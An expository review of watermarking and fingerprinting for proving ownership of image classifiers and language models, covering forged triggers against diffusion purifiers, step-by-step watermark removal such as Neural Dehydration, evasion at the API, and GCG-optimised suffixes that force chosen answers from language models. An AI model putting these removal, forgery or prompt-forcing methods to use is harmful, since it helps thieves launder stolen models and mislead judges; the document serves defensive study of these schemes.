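A judge could keep the choice of purifier secret, or pick one at random for each case. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the forgery experiment with Bao, tested how much this secrecy helps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They made adversarial examples using one fast, public diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tried them on eight others, including a simple averaging filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure. The attacker had no access to those eight or feedback from them.

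At a budget of 4/255, half the larger budget in the forgery experiment, the untargeted attack succeeded 58% to 96% of the time, depending on the purifier. Against DiffPure it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 6% for plain PGD. Its success rate against DiffPure rose to 98% at 8/255, and at 16/255 it succeeded every time against all eight purifiers.

Most forgeries are closer to targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, plain PGD never produced the chosen label after DiffPure purified the input, while the adaptive attack did so 66% of the time. But if each picture has its own hash, an untargeted attack is enough, because the forger can adjust the hash to fit whatever wrong label the model gives.

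The attack took 2.3 minutes per picture, so 20 triggers would take about 46 minutes and 1,000 about a day and a half. Its success depends heavily on which public purifier is used to make the examples. Those made through an averaging filter worked against DiffPure only 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues think strong purifiers leave similar parts of a picture open to attack, so a change that survives one strong purifier tends to survive the others.

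Wesego and Rooshenas, however, made smooth adversarial examples against DiffPure and found that TARO still got 95% of them right. Keeping the judge's purifier secret may therefore help if it is unlike any the forger has practised on, but it doesn't help much when every candidate is a standard one.

If 66% of a forger's triggers matched after purification, a set of 20 would reach 10 matches 96% of the time, compared with 85% for a genuine watermark with standard training. The comparison is rough because the 66% comes from ImageNet-style pictures and a larger budget than the CIFAR-10 experiment used. Even so, purification can't be the judge's main protection against a forger who has the model's weights.

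### Transferable triggers

A false accuser's triggers have to work on an unknown classifier and also survive an unknown purifier. This should be harder than either task alone, but nobody measured it in these experiments. Bao and colleagues forged triggers for a model they had access to, and Wang and colleagues used the same classifier with every purifier.

The false claims described in the previous section used a budget of 16/255, twice the larger budget in the forgery experiment. That increase alone may not be enough to survive purification, since plain targeted PGD failed completely against DiffPure at 16/255 even when the attacker knew the classifier. Purification would probably defeat an accuser who hadn't planned for it.

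An accuser who expected purification could put a purifier in front of every model used to make the triggers and choose better stand-ins. Wang and colleagues found that untargeted PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers only 6% of the time on average at 16/255. Examples made on an adversarially trained network fooled ordinary classifiers 79% of the time. Such networks respond mainly to changes in the meaningful parts of a picture, which may also be harder to purify away. The match rate would be lower than 79%, because the suspect's model must make the exact mistake the accuser registered. But with 100 random labels and a threshold of 29%, the accuser needs only about 30 matches.

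Diffusion models could also produce the triggers. A false accuser could generate pictures like the honest triggers of Zhu and colleagues but register wrong labels for them. Purification would have little to remove because these pictures never contained a perturbation.

The judge's better defence is still to try the triggers on independent models, both before and after purifying them.

### Honest triggers that purification damages

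Some honest owners rely on the kind of detail that a purifier removes. Frontier stitching, for example, uses adversarial examples with correct labels. Successful purification turns these back into ordinary pictures, which models that were not stolen also label correctly, so the judge could rule against an innocent developer.

Fingerprints made from adversarial examples would fail by missing real theft, because a stolen copy may stop making the original's mistakes once the inputs are purified.

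Yang and colleagues tested simpler processing on ComMark, whose triggers are photographs with traces of compression. On CIFAR-10, the marked model still gave the target label to 98.8% of triggers after blurring, 100% after added noise, 95.3% after JPEG 2000 compression and 88.6% after WebP compression. Its training had included all these operations. Without them in training, the figures were 83.2% for blurring, 99.8% for noise, 82.6% for JPEG 2000 and 55.8% for WebP. Blurring also didn't turn ordinary photographs into triggers, since the marked model gave the target label to only 10.3% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

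These results suggest that ComMark could survive a mild low-pass filter. It may not survive diffusion purification, which also generates new detail to replace what it removes. The trigger is a picture without certain fine detail, and DiffPure might well put some back.

| Honest triggers | Probable effect of purification | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with hash labels | Some matches lost | With DiffPure: 99% falls to 59%, or to 83% with special training |
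| Compressed photographs (ComMark) | Survive blurring; may not survive DiffPure | Blurring, noise and other compression only |
| Photographs with an added noise pattern | Mark removed | Added noise and JPEG compression both defeat the mark |
| Abstract images | May become more like photographs | Blurring and rebuilding defeat the mark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet |
| Noise pictures from a hash chain | Noise removed or turned into a picture | Not measured |
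| Adversarial examples with correct labels | Innocent models match too | Not measured |
| Adversarial fingerprints | Stolen copies stop matching | Not measured |
| Stamped logos and collages | Probably survive, since the features are large | Not measured with DiffPure |

An owner can produce the missing results for their own model before registering anything. They purify the triggers with several public purifiers, then test them on the marked model, a few extracted copies and some independent models. If the copies no longer match, or the independent models start to match, the owner needs different triggers or training that includes purified pictures.

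A judge should query the suspect's model with both the original and the purified triggers, and compare any drop in matches with the drop on the accuser's own model. An accuser who registered the triggers in time and can produce training records showing that the mark was trained in shouldn't lose the case only because a purifier erased it.

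## How a thief erases or hides the watermark

A thief can use a purifier, just as a judge can. Cleaning every picture before the stolen model classifies it may damage the owner's triggers. The thief can also alter the model so that it no longer gives the triggers the owner's labels. Either method only has to bring the match rate below the decision threshold, which under the mixed rule is 29% for random labels on CIFAR-10. The thief also has to keep the model accurate, at a much lower cost than honest training.

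### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest attack is to continue training on ordinary pictures and hope that the model forgets the triggers. Adi and colleagues tested four versions:

- train only the last layer
- train every layer
- replace the last layer with random weights and train only that layer
- replace the last layer with random weights and train every layer

The thief could use as many pictures and training passes as the owner had. Models watermarked from scratch kept roughly the same match rate in all four tests, while those watermarked after training lost most on CIFAR-100 in the last one.

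*Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that many watermarks seemed to survive fine-tuning because earlier tests used only small learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Gan and colleagues started with a fairly large rate and fine-tuned for 30 passes on CIFAR-10 pictures that the owner hadn't used. The match rate fell from 99.6% to 56.8% for photographs stamped with "TEST", and from 100% to 18.8% for triggers taken from an unrelated dataset.

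Abstract images with random labels also suffer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, fine-tuned a marked CIFAR-10 model on only 1,000 pictures with a large learning rate. It then matched about 25% of its triggers, and its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.0%. (Lu and colleagues rescale their match rates so that the threshold is always 50%. The figures here undo that rescaling.)

A match rate of 25% is below the mixed threshold but still incriminating, because an innocent model would match at least 25 of 100 triggers only about once in 77,000 tries. With 200 triggers, the same rate means 50 matches, and an innocent model would get at least that many about once in a billion tries. An owner with more triggers can therefore ask for a lower threshold, which forces the thief to erase more of the watermark.

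Pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, and its effect varies greatly between schemes. When Lu and colleagues deleted 80% of the weights, a model marked with EWE still matched all its triggers and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A model marked with pictures from an unrelated dataset matched only about 1% of its triggers, but its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 78.7%.

### Extraction, once or twice

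Extraction can also remove a mark, but it requires much more data than fine-tuning. In tests by Lu and colleagues, copies extracted with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures were less than 49% accurate. With a third of the training set, three copies reached 82% to 87%, compared with 93% to 94% for the originals. The copy of the model marked with a noise pattern still matched about 80% of the triggers, compared with 24% for EWE and 14% for frontier stitching.

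Extracting a second copy from the first doesn't necessarily help the thief. Yang and colleagues tried this on DeepTracer, the scheme that uses collages of four classes. After two rounds, the match rate was between 89% and 100%, while accuracy had fallen from 85.7% to between 70.8% and 81.1%.

A better plan is to extract the model once and then attack the copy, since the thief has the copy's weights. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) describes WRK, a removal attack against watermarks designed to survive extraction. These watermarks rely on individual odd pictures, which distort the model's decision boundary, and WRK exploits those distortions. The paper's own watermark, CFW, relies on features of a whole class instead, and it did well in Hu and colleagues' comparison. After both extraction and WRK, CFW still had a match rate of at least 70.15%.

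### Reconstructing the triggers

Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures removes a watermark only as a side effect. In Neural Dehydration, Lu and colleagues' attack, the thief tries to work out what the triggers look like and train the model to forget them. The thief needs the weights but doesn't have to know which watermarking scheme the owner used.

Training a model repeatedly on the triggers leaves traces in its batch-normalisation layers, and the attack exploits these traces. Most image networks have these layers, which store the average and variance of the signals that passed through them during training.

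1. For each class c, the thief starts with 250 pictures of random noise and adjusts them until the model puts them in that class and their signals resemble the stored ones.
2. The thief checks whether the mark uses a single target class. To do this, they add noise to both the recovered pictures and the weights, and see how often the model's answer stays the same. A class that is much more stable than the rest is probably the target, because the model has learned unusually varied pictures for it.
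3. The thief splits each batch of recovered pictures in half, according to how strongly they activate the neurons most typical of that batch. One half should resemble ordinary pictures and the other half the triggers.
4. The thief fine-tunes the model for ten passes, giving new labels to the pictures that resemble triggers.

The first step solves

minimise over B: Σ L(f(x̂), c) + R(B)

where B is the batch of recovered pictures x̂. The penalty R keeps the pictures reasonably smooth and includes the term

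Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(B) − μ_l‖² + ‖σ²_l(B) − σ²_l‖² )

Here μ_l and σ²_l are the average and variance stored in layer l, and μ_l(B) and σ²_l(B) are those of the recovered batch. The sum leaves out the last two such layers, which leaves the search freer to find unusual pictures.

In the fourth step, the thief chooses new labels according to the kind of watermark. If the watermark has one target class, the thief gives each suspected trigger a random label other than the target. The more ordinary half keeps the target label, which helps preserve accuracy. If the triggers have various labels, the thief assigns them all to the class that looked least stable in the second step, and assigns that class's own pictures to the next least stable class.

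Lu and colleagues tested the attack on ten watermarking schemes, using 1,000 correctly labelled pictures. The table shows the results for six of the schemes, in per cent. Every model matched all its triggers before the attack.

| Triggers | CIFAR-10 accuracy, before and after | CIFAR-10 match rate after | CIFAR-100 accuracy, before and after | CIFAR-100 match rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped text, one label | 93.8, 93.1 | 3 | 76.3, 75.1 | 0 |
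| Unrelated pictures, one label | 93.7, 92.7 | 0 | 75.9, 73.1 | 9 |
| EWE, one label | 94.0, 93.3 | 0 | 67.7, 67.1 | 0 |
| Abstract images, random labels | 93.9, 86.0 | 13 | 75.6, 64.8 | 22 |
| Ordinary pictures, random labels | 92.9, 88.2 | 7 | 76.0, 62.8 | 20 |
| Frontier stitching, correct labels | 93.0, 88.1 | 12 | 65.8, 65.4 | 17 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack removed all ten watermarks. The watermark made of abstract images lasted best, but it matched only 13 times in 100, and a model that wasn't stolen would match at least that often about one time in five.

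The CIFAR-100 results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the attack erases all ten schemes. Seven of the ten marks stayed above the threshold that Lu and colleagues set for them. The model marked with abstract images still matched 22 of 100 triggers. With 100 classes and random labels, a model that wasn't stolen would do that less than once in 10²² tries, so the owner would still have overwhelming evidence. The thief's model would also have lost nearly 11 percentage points of accuracy.

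Marks with a single target class are much easier to remove. Lu and colleagues erased five of them from CIFAR-10 models without using any pictures of their own, which lowered the models' accuracy by 3.3 to 5.5 points. When they used 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 pictures to attack a mark made of abstract images with random labels, the CIFAR-10 model still matched about 31% of its triggers, although its accuracy had dropped to 80.4%. Random labels therefore protect the owner against this attack and also make the binomial calculation valid.

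Owners can try to divert the second step with decoy triggers. Lu and colleagues added 200 decoys with one shared label to a model that already had 100 real triggers with various labels. The attack then targeted the decoys, and more than 90% of the real triggers still matched. The decoys lowered the model's accuracy by about three points. But a thief who suspects decoys can skip the detection step and treat every mark as having various labels. This also removed both single-label marks that Lu and colleagues tested, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 2.5 more points.

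### Hardening the weights with adversarial changes

Gan and colleagues looked for the reason marks are so easy to remove. They measured how far an attack moves the weights as a share of the weights' overall size:

distance = ‖θ − θ_w‖ / ‖θ_w‖

where θ_w is the marked model's weights and θ the altered ones. Fine-tuning moved them by 0.14 and removed most of the mark. In the most damaging direction, a distance of only 0.03 brought the match rate close to zero while the model stayed accurate. A marked model evidently has many accurate, unmarked neighbours, and a thief only has to reach one of them.

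Their remedy resembles adversarial training, except that they perturb the weights instead of the pictures. At each training step, they look for the small change to the weights that most damages the mark, then train the model to recognise the triggers despite that change:

minimise over θ: L(θ, D) + α · max L(θ + δ, T), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖

D is the ordinary training data, T the trigger set, δ the change to the weights and α the weight given to the triggers. Finding the worst δ exactly would be impractical, so they take a single step in the direction in which the trigger loss rises fastest:

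δ = ε‖θ‖ · ∇L(θ, T) / ‖∇L(θ, T)‖

They set ε at 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

The method barely helped at first. After fine-tuning, the match rate for stamped text was 58.1%, compared with 56.8% without it. Gan and colleagues suspected the batch-normalisation layers. During embedding, these layers adjusted their signals using averages from the triggers, but a thief fine-tunes on ordinary pictures, which have different averages. When the owner used averages from ordinary pictures for the triggers too, the match rate after fine-tuning rose to 96.6%.

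Gan and colleagues then ran six removal attacks on each model. The table gives the models' accuracy before the attacks and their match rates afterwards, in per cent.

| Dataset and triggers | Ordinary embedding: accuracy | Average match rate | Hardened embedding: accuracy | Average match rate | Lowest match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stamped text | 93.9 | 40 | 93.4 | 90 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, noise pattern | 93.6 | 15 | 93.5 | 54 | 3 |
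| CIFAR-10, unrelated pictures | 93.5 | 24 | 93.3 | 94 | 87 |
| ImageNet subset, stamped text | 74.8 | 20 | 72.3 | 60 | 21 |
| ImageNet subset, noise pattern | 74.5 | 10 | 71.5 | 34 | 1 |
| ImageNet subset, unrelated pictures | 74.7 | 49 | 73.6 | 93 | 82 |

The method barely reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it lowers accuracy by one to three points on the ImageNet subset. The choice of triggers matters as much as the hardening. Watermarks that used unrelated pictures as triggers survived every attack, while those that used a noise pattern were still easy to remove.

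Neural network laundering, the attack that nearly wiped out the noise pattern, reconstructs the trigger pattern and then trains the model to forget it. It does badly against watermarks that use unrelated pictures, because the pictures have no common pattern to reconstruct. Neural Dehydration doesn't need a common pattern, and it removed this kind of watermark from an ordinary marked model. Gan and colleagues did not include it in their six attacks, so an owner should test a hardened model against it before relying on the hardening. Lu and colleagues have published their code for Neural Dehydration.

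Gan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes a limit on how far the thief moves the weights. A real thief has no such limit and only needs the model to stay accurate. The watermarks in the hardened models survived fine-tuning that moved an ordinary marked model several times further than ε. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result and not a guarantee.

### Adversarial training by the thief

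Adversarial training, which Liu and colleagues tested as a defence against false claims, can also help a thief. It moves the decision boundary away from ordinary pictures, which could weaken fingerprints that depend on where that boundary lies. In their test, it cut an innocent model's match rate by about two-thirds, and a stolen copy would probably lose matches too. It should not help a thief against frontier stitching, because that method's triggers have correct labels.

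DeepTracer's collages don't rely on small perturbations, so adversarial training should affect them less. Yang and colleagues extracted copies of a CIFAR-10 model while training the copies on adversarial examples, with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1.00. These copies matched 89% to 96% of the triggers, compared with 99% for a copy made without adversarial training.

This test may have been too weak. The copies' accuracy stayed between 74% and 75.4% at every budget, even though a budget of 1.00 would let a pixel take any value if colours run from 0 to 1. Adversarial training that strong would normally lower accuracy noticeably, so the copies may have learned little from it.

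In a second test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an extracted copy on adversarial examples and reported match rates above 80%. But the same accuracy and match rates appear, in the same order, in their results for fine-tuning with different loss functions. One set was probably copied by mistake, and a judge should not rely on either until the researchers correct the paper.

### Hiding the mark at the API

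A thief who controls the API can try to stop the triggers from working without changing the model. Giving random answers to some queries works poorly if the thief can't tell which queries are triggers. With ten classes and a model that matches every trigger, the thief would have to randomise 79% of all answers to bring the match rate down to 29%. A classifier with 94% accuracy would then be right only about 28% of the time.

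The thief therefore needs a detector. If it recognises a share d of the triggers and the service answers those at random, then

match rate = (1 − d) · m + d/L

where m is the model's match rate without the detector and L is the number of classes. If m is 100%, the detector has to catch at least 79% of the triggers. It must also have few false alarms, because each one may give a customer a wrong answer.

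Standard anomaly detectors missed most of the triggers in Yang and colleagues' tests of DeepTracer. The better of two detectors caught 37% of the triggers on Fashion-MNIST, 17% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100, while flagging at most 0.6% of ordinary pictures. On extracted copies, it caught between 2% and 16%.

Yang and colleagues report that the same two detectors caught no triggers from ComMark, the scheme that uses compression as its trigger. But the detectors are a weak test, because they also caught none of Adi and colleagues' abstract images, which any person would notice immediately. A thief who knows that the owner uses collages could make thousands and train a detector on them.

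The thief can also alter every picture, without having to recognise the triggers. DeepTracer's lowest match rates were 71% after blurring and 64% after added noise. Heavy cropping pushed the match rate below the 20% threshold, but it also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy.

Compressing incoming pictures is a risky way for a thief to defend against ComMark. Saving them as JPEGs at the owner's quality setting would turn the customers' photographs into triggers, and the service would give most of them the same label. With WebP, the service would mislabel fewer photographs, but most of the owner's triggers would still work.

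Diffusion purification threatens the owner more, since it removed about 40% of the genuine matches in Bao and colleagues' experiment. An extracted copy may start with fewer matches. If it matched 50% of the triggers and lost the same proportion, it would match about 30%, barely above the mixed threshold. If the judge then purified the triggers as well, the owner could lose still more matches.

A thief has to purify every customer's picture, though, which is more work than a judge has to do, and the delay may be too long for a service that needs quick answers. Training on filtered pictures, which helps a mark survive the judge's purifier, should also help it survive the thief's.

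### How ComMark and DeepTracer hold up

Both schemes did well against routine changes to the model. Yang and colleagues tried all four kinds of fine-tuning on DeepTracer's original marked models, and the lowest match rate was 56.7%, on CIFAR-100, after they replaced the last layer and trained every layer. Pruning removed the mark only after deleting at least 90% of the weights, by which point the models were unusable. Storing the CIFAR-10 model's weights with three bits each lowered its accuracy from about 85% to 76%, but the model still matched every trigger.

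DeepTracer models retrained for new tasks had average match rates of 74% or more. Each new task had the same number of classes as the old one, so the target label still existed. A thief who retrains the model for a task with fewer classes may remove that label, which would leave the owner with nothing to match.

ComMark's CIFAR-10 model kept a match rate of 98.1% after fine-tuning and more than 95% after Yang and colleagues pruned 90% of its weights. But they used the mildest of the four versions of fine-tuning, which changes only the last layer. This left the earlier layers, which probably detect the traces of compression, unchanged.

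The tests of ComMark and DeepTracer don't include Neural Dehydration, and both schemes use a single target class, the kind of mark it removes most easily. Tying the mark to ordinary features may not be enough, since EWE does that too and none of its triggers matched after the attack. Using more triggers may help more. When Lu and colleagues increased EWE's trigger set to 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, about 61% still matched after the attack. ComMark also uses a tenth of the training pictures, as does DeepTracer in the second half of its training. However, Lu and colleagues expect the attack to become effective again if the thief has some pictures and skips the step that splits the recovered batches.

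A thief who wants only part of a model can also evade detection more easily. Yang and colleagues extracted just 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a model watermarked with DeepTracer, avoiding the four classes used in the collages. The copy was 74.2% accurate and matched 27.6% of the triggers, not far above the 20% threshold.

### A thief who knows the scheme

Most removal tests assume the thief doesn't know how the owner made the triggers. This assumption is often unrealistic, because the schemes are public and a thief who logs queries may have the whole trigger set after the first investigation.

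Yang and colleagues tested such a thief against DeepTracer. In one test, the thief knew only that the triggers were collages of four classes, so the thief made collages from random classes, gave them random labels and fine-tuned an extracted CIFAR-10 copy on them. The match rate fell sharply but stayed above 40%. When the thief also knew which four classes to use, the rate fell to 27.1%.

Yang and colleagues count this as a success because 27.1% is above their threshold, but the margin is small. Some of the thief's random labels were presumably the target label, which would have reinforced the mark. A thief who first identified the target class, as Neural Dehydration does, could avoid assigning that label. The thief could also start with a less faithful copy, such as the DenseNet-161 copy described earlier, which even a much weaker attack could take below 20%.

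The secret classes are hard to guess from the outside. Yang and colleagues simulated a thief who repeats the owner's selection method on an extracted copy of the model. They tried this with three different datasets, and the thief never found more than two of the four classes. But anyone who sees a few of the collages can identify the classes from them.

A thief who guesses that ComMark's secret is compression can attack the mark without seeing any triggers. They can label ordinary photographs with the stolen model, save them as JPEGs at several quality settings, and fine-tune every layer on the compressed versions with those labels. This teaches the model to ignore compression, which is all the mark relies on. None of the ComMark tests described here included this attack, so an owner should try it before registering the mark.

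## Proving ownership of a language model

A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list, so a judge can calculate how often an unrelated model would match a trigger by luck. A language model writes text, so the answer assigned to a trigger prompt may be a word, a number or a whole sentence, and there is no number of classes to put into the binomial formula.

### Why text is harder to match

How often an independent model matches the owner's registered answer by chance depends on the answer. If the owner trains a model to reply to a nonsense prompt with an invented word, other models will almost never give that word, whereas nearly all of them will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Most cases lie in between, and the judge can only find the rate by testing independent models. Even an answer that looks random may be common. Language models asked for a random number tend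 to favour a few, such as 42, so an owner who registered 42 would get matches from independent models.

Sampling is a second problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how randomly the model picks each token. Near zero, the token with the highest score almost always wins, while a higher temperature makes other tokens more likely. If the assigned answer is 50 tokens long and a stolen model produces each correct token with a probability of 95%, it returns the whole answer only about 8% of the time. Short answers are more reliable, and the judge can send each prompt several times, but the suspect controls the temperature and can raise it.

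Language models have much more in common than two classifiers trained on different photographs. Their developers use much of the same web text, some of it written by other companies' models, and many start from the same public model. If two companies each fine-tune Llama, Meta's openly available model, neither has copied the other. But a trigger that elicits behavior inherited from Llama will match both models, and one company could use it to accuse the other of copying. The judge should therefore include other models derived from the same public model among the independent models used for comparison.

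### Prompt and answer pairs trained into the model

The simplest design is the same as for classifiers. The owner picks secret prompts, assigns each an answer and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. An early version, WLM, trained a model to answer "Positive" whenever the odd token "cf" appeared. Instructional Fingerprinting, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, hides the secret in a longer prompt worded like an instruction and trains the model on it through an adapter, a small set of additional weights. According to *iSeal*, this method makes the pair harder to remove by fine-tuning.

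*iSeal* compares the two methods on four language models. After further training on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, the models marked with Instructional Fingerprinting still gave every assigned answer, while those marked with WLM gave 73% to 76% of them. Marking a model with 13 billion weights took five minutes with Instructional Fingerprinting and nearly four hours with WLM. But both methods made the models noticeably worse. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the unmarked models scored 54% to 64%, and those marked with Instructional Fingerprinting 49% or 50%. These figures come from tests of a competing scheme, so an owner should repeat the tests before ruling the method out.

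The owner can choose any prompt and any answer as a secret pair, which makes false claims possible, as it does with pictures. An accuser could look for unusual answers that somebody else's model already gives and register them, with their prompts, as the secret pairs.

### Answers chosen by a hash

Chain & Hash, published by Russinovich and Salem in 2024, takes the choice of answers away from the owner, much as a joint hash does for picture labels. It works roughly like this:

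1. The owner writes a set of prompts q₁ to q_k and a list of possible answers, for example 256 words.
2. The owner hashes all the prompts and all the possible answers together, and the result decides which answer belongs to which prompt.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model to give those answers.

With 256 possible answers c₀ to c₂₅₅, the rule for prompt i could be

answer i = c_j, where j = H(q₁, …, q_k, c₀, …, c₂₅₅, i) mod 256

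This lets the judge again calculate the probability of a match by chance. Even a model that always answers with a word from the list has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching on each prompt. As with pictures, a forger can't adjust the prompts one by one, because changing any prompt would change all the answers.

Ten prompts are convincing evidence only if nearly all of them have to match, because a forger can keep trying new versions of the list. Matching all ten would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. If the judge accepts five matches, about 4.5 billion attempts are enough, and an ordinary computer can compute that many hashes.

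The judge also has to check that the entries on the list differ from each other and that the chosen answer makes no sense as a reply to its prompt. If all 256 entries were "Paris", the hash would select "Paris" for every question about France.

### Prompts that force a chosen answer

An owner whose model has already leaked can't train anything into it, but can look for prompts that make it behave in an unusual way. TRAP, which Gubri and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks the model for a random number and adds a string of odd-looking text that makes it answer with a number the owner chose beforehand, such as 314. To find the string, the owner minimises

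−log P(314 | request + suffix)

PGD can't do this, because it changes pixels by small amounts and there is nothing halfway between two words. TRAP instead uses a method called GCG, which calculates the gradient to find token replacements that look promising, tries many of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text usually reads like gibberish.

The suffix fits one model very closely, so false matches are rare, but the model may no longer give the number after a thief fine-tunes it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, which describes a newer scheme called TCF, reports a test of both effects. When the researchers queried a Llama model through a commercial API, it gave TRAP's numbers 45% of the time, while three unrelated models never did. TRAP did much worse on fine-tuned, pruned and otherwise altered models, with an average AUC of 0.79.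 The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Each TRAP trigger also took about two hours and twenty minutes to make and check, even for a small model with 1.7 billion weights.

### iSeal: an encoder outside the model

*iSeal*, from November 2025, assumes that the thief controls everything the API returns and may share the judge's prompts with other thieves. It therefore keeps part of the secret outside the model:

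1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and chooses some ordinary texts, such as news items.
2. The authority uses the key to generate the weights of a small encoder, which turns each text into what looks like a random string.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model to turn the string back into the text, while the encoder stays fixed.
4. In a dispute, the judge encodes one of the texts, sends the string to the suspect's API and compares the reply with the original text.

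If E is the encoder, M the suspect's model and x the text, the judge finds that the model is derived when

similarity( D(M(E(x))), x ) > α

The similarity is a BLEU score, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. D decodes an error-correcting code of the kind used in QR codes. The owner trains the model to produce the text with redundant symbols, so the judge can recover the text even if the thief alters part of the reply. A code with 2t redundant symbols can correct up to t wrong ones.

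Marked versions of 12 language models passed the ownership test every time, including after fine-tuning. The test never succeeded with random strings, or with strings from an encoder whose key was guessed or differed from the real key in one place. The paper calls the loss in quality minimal, which is true for three of the four models in its main comparison but not for Mistral-7B, whose SuperGLUE score fell from 64% to 55%.

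The most useful protection against false ownership claims is that the authority chooses both the key and the texts, so an accuser can't search for inputs that support a claim to an existing model. But a thief with the stolen weights could still apply for a key and train a second mark into the model, so the judge needs the dates of both registrations.

According to the paper, two owners would receive the same key with a probability of only 16⁻³². This practically rules out a mix-up between owners, but it isn't the probability that an independent model will reproduce the text. The best evidence on that is a test in which 100 samples clearly separated unmarked models from marked ones. Even if none of 100 prompts triggers a false match, the true rate of false matches could still be about 3%, so a judge should ask for several texts rather than one.

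The encoder may be the weakest part. In the main experiments it has two linear layers, and the proof of its secrecy covers only attackers who have seen a limited number of examples. An attacker with enough pairs of texts and strings may be able to solve for a linear encoder's weights. The researchers tried AES, a standard cipher, instead, but with the same amount of training the models recovered the text at most 2% of the time. A thief could also refuse to answer the strings, which are conspicuous because few customers send a chatbot long runs of hexadecimal digits.

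### TCF: four possible answers

TCF, from August 2026, avoids open-ended text by asking multiple-choice questions. The judge only has to read a single letter, A, B, C or D. The owner makes each trigger as follows:

1. Ask the protected model a question from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and note its answer, say B.
2. Choose the letter that the model considers least likely, say D.
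3. Use GCG to find a prefix that makes the model answer D.
4. Send the prompt several times and keep it if the model answers D consistently.

The owner measures how strongly the prefix changes the model's mind with the margin

Γ = min{ L(with prefix), −L(without prefix) }, where L = log[ q / (1 − q) ]

and q is the probability of the target letter. If Γ is 2, the model gives that letter less than 12% of the time without the prefix and more than 88% of the time with it.

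The owner stops the search once the margin reaches a preset level, because very strong prefixes also push independent models towards the target.

The researchers made 20 triggers for each of four protected models. The table gives match rates as percentages. The averages come from a separate diagnostic set of models, so they don't correspond exactly to the AUCs.

| Protected model | Protected model itself | Derived models, average | Independent models, average | AUC |
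|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100 | 68 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90 | 67 | 31 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 65 | 45 | 29 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 43 | 16 | 1.00 |

TCF's average AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.913 for the best of three older methods. TCF clearly ranks derived models above independent ones, but a judge has to decide about a single suspect, and the evidence for that is weaker. A derived Mistral model matched 43% of the triggers on average, or about nine out of 20. A model guessing among four letters would get at least nine matches about once in 25 tries. It would get at least 11 about once in 250 tries, whereas guessing among ten classes would almost never produce that many.

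Using more triggers would strengthen the evidence. With 200 triggers, a guessing model would match 43% of them less than once in ten million tries. Each trigger takes about 20 minutes to make for the smallest model, so 200 would take nearly three days, which is reasonable for a company that expects a dispute. But the binomial formula behind this probability is only a rough guide, because the independent models in the Qwen3-1.7B Base test matched 31% of the triggers on average, more than guessing would produce.

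In the test through a commercial API, the scores again ranked the models correctly but gave weak proof of ownership. The protected Llama model matched 29% of its own triggers, while the three unrelated models matched between 0% and 12%. The AUC is therefore perfect, but 29% is hardly better than guessing letters at random.

### TOPF: checking how likely the text is

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) presents TOPF, a scheme that works without requiring any particular answer from the suspect model. It is based on the idea that a stolen model may phrase its reply differently each time, but the original model will still assign a high probability to the words it uses.

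The judge sends the suspect a small sample of ordinary public prompts about logic, mathematics and programming, and keeps the replies. The owner then runs each reply through the protected model and through several reference models, which anyone can download. For every token yₜ in a reply to prompt x, each model M gives

log P_M(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is how likely M would have been to write that token at that point. A small network turns the table of numbers into a compact signature. The owner has trained this network on replies from the protected model and the reference models, so that signatures from the same model are close together. The final score is p · s, where s measures how close the suspect's signature is to the protected model's, and p measures how much closer it is to the protected model's signature than to those of the reference models.

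TOPF needs only text from the suspect, and the owner calculates all the probabilities on their own computers. TOPMark, the image scheme, instead uses probabilities from the suspect's API.

The researchers tested TOPF on suspect models that used different instructions, looked up documents, rephrased their inputs, or had been fine-tuned, merged or compressed. The table shows the percentage of derived models that each method identified when it wrongly flagged 3% of the others. GCG failed to find working TRAP prompts for the three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

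| Protected model | Type | TOPF | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 93 | No working prompts |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 89 | No working prompts |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | 90 | No working prompts |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 54 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 100 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 87 | 69 |

TOPF is the better method overall and seems to be an advance for reasoning models. But it did worse than TRAP on Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody can tell in advance which models will be difficult. A false alarm rate of 3% is far too high to prove ownership, though it is acceptable for deciding which services to investigate further.

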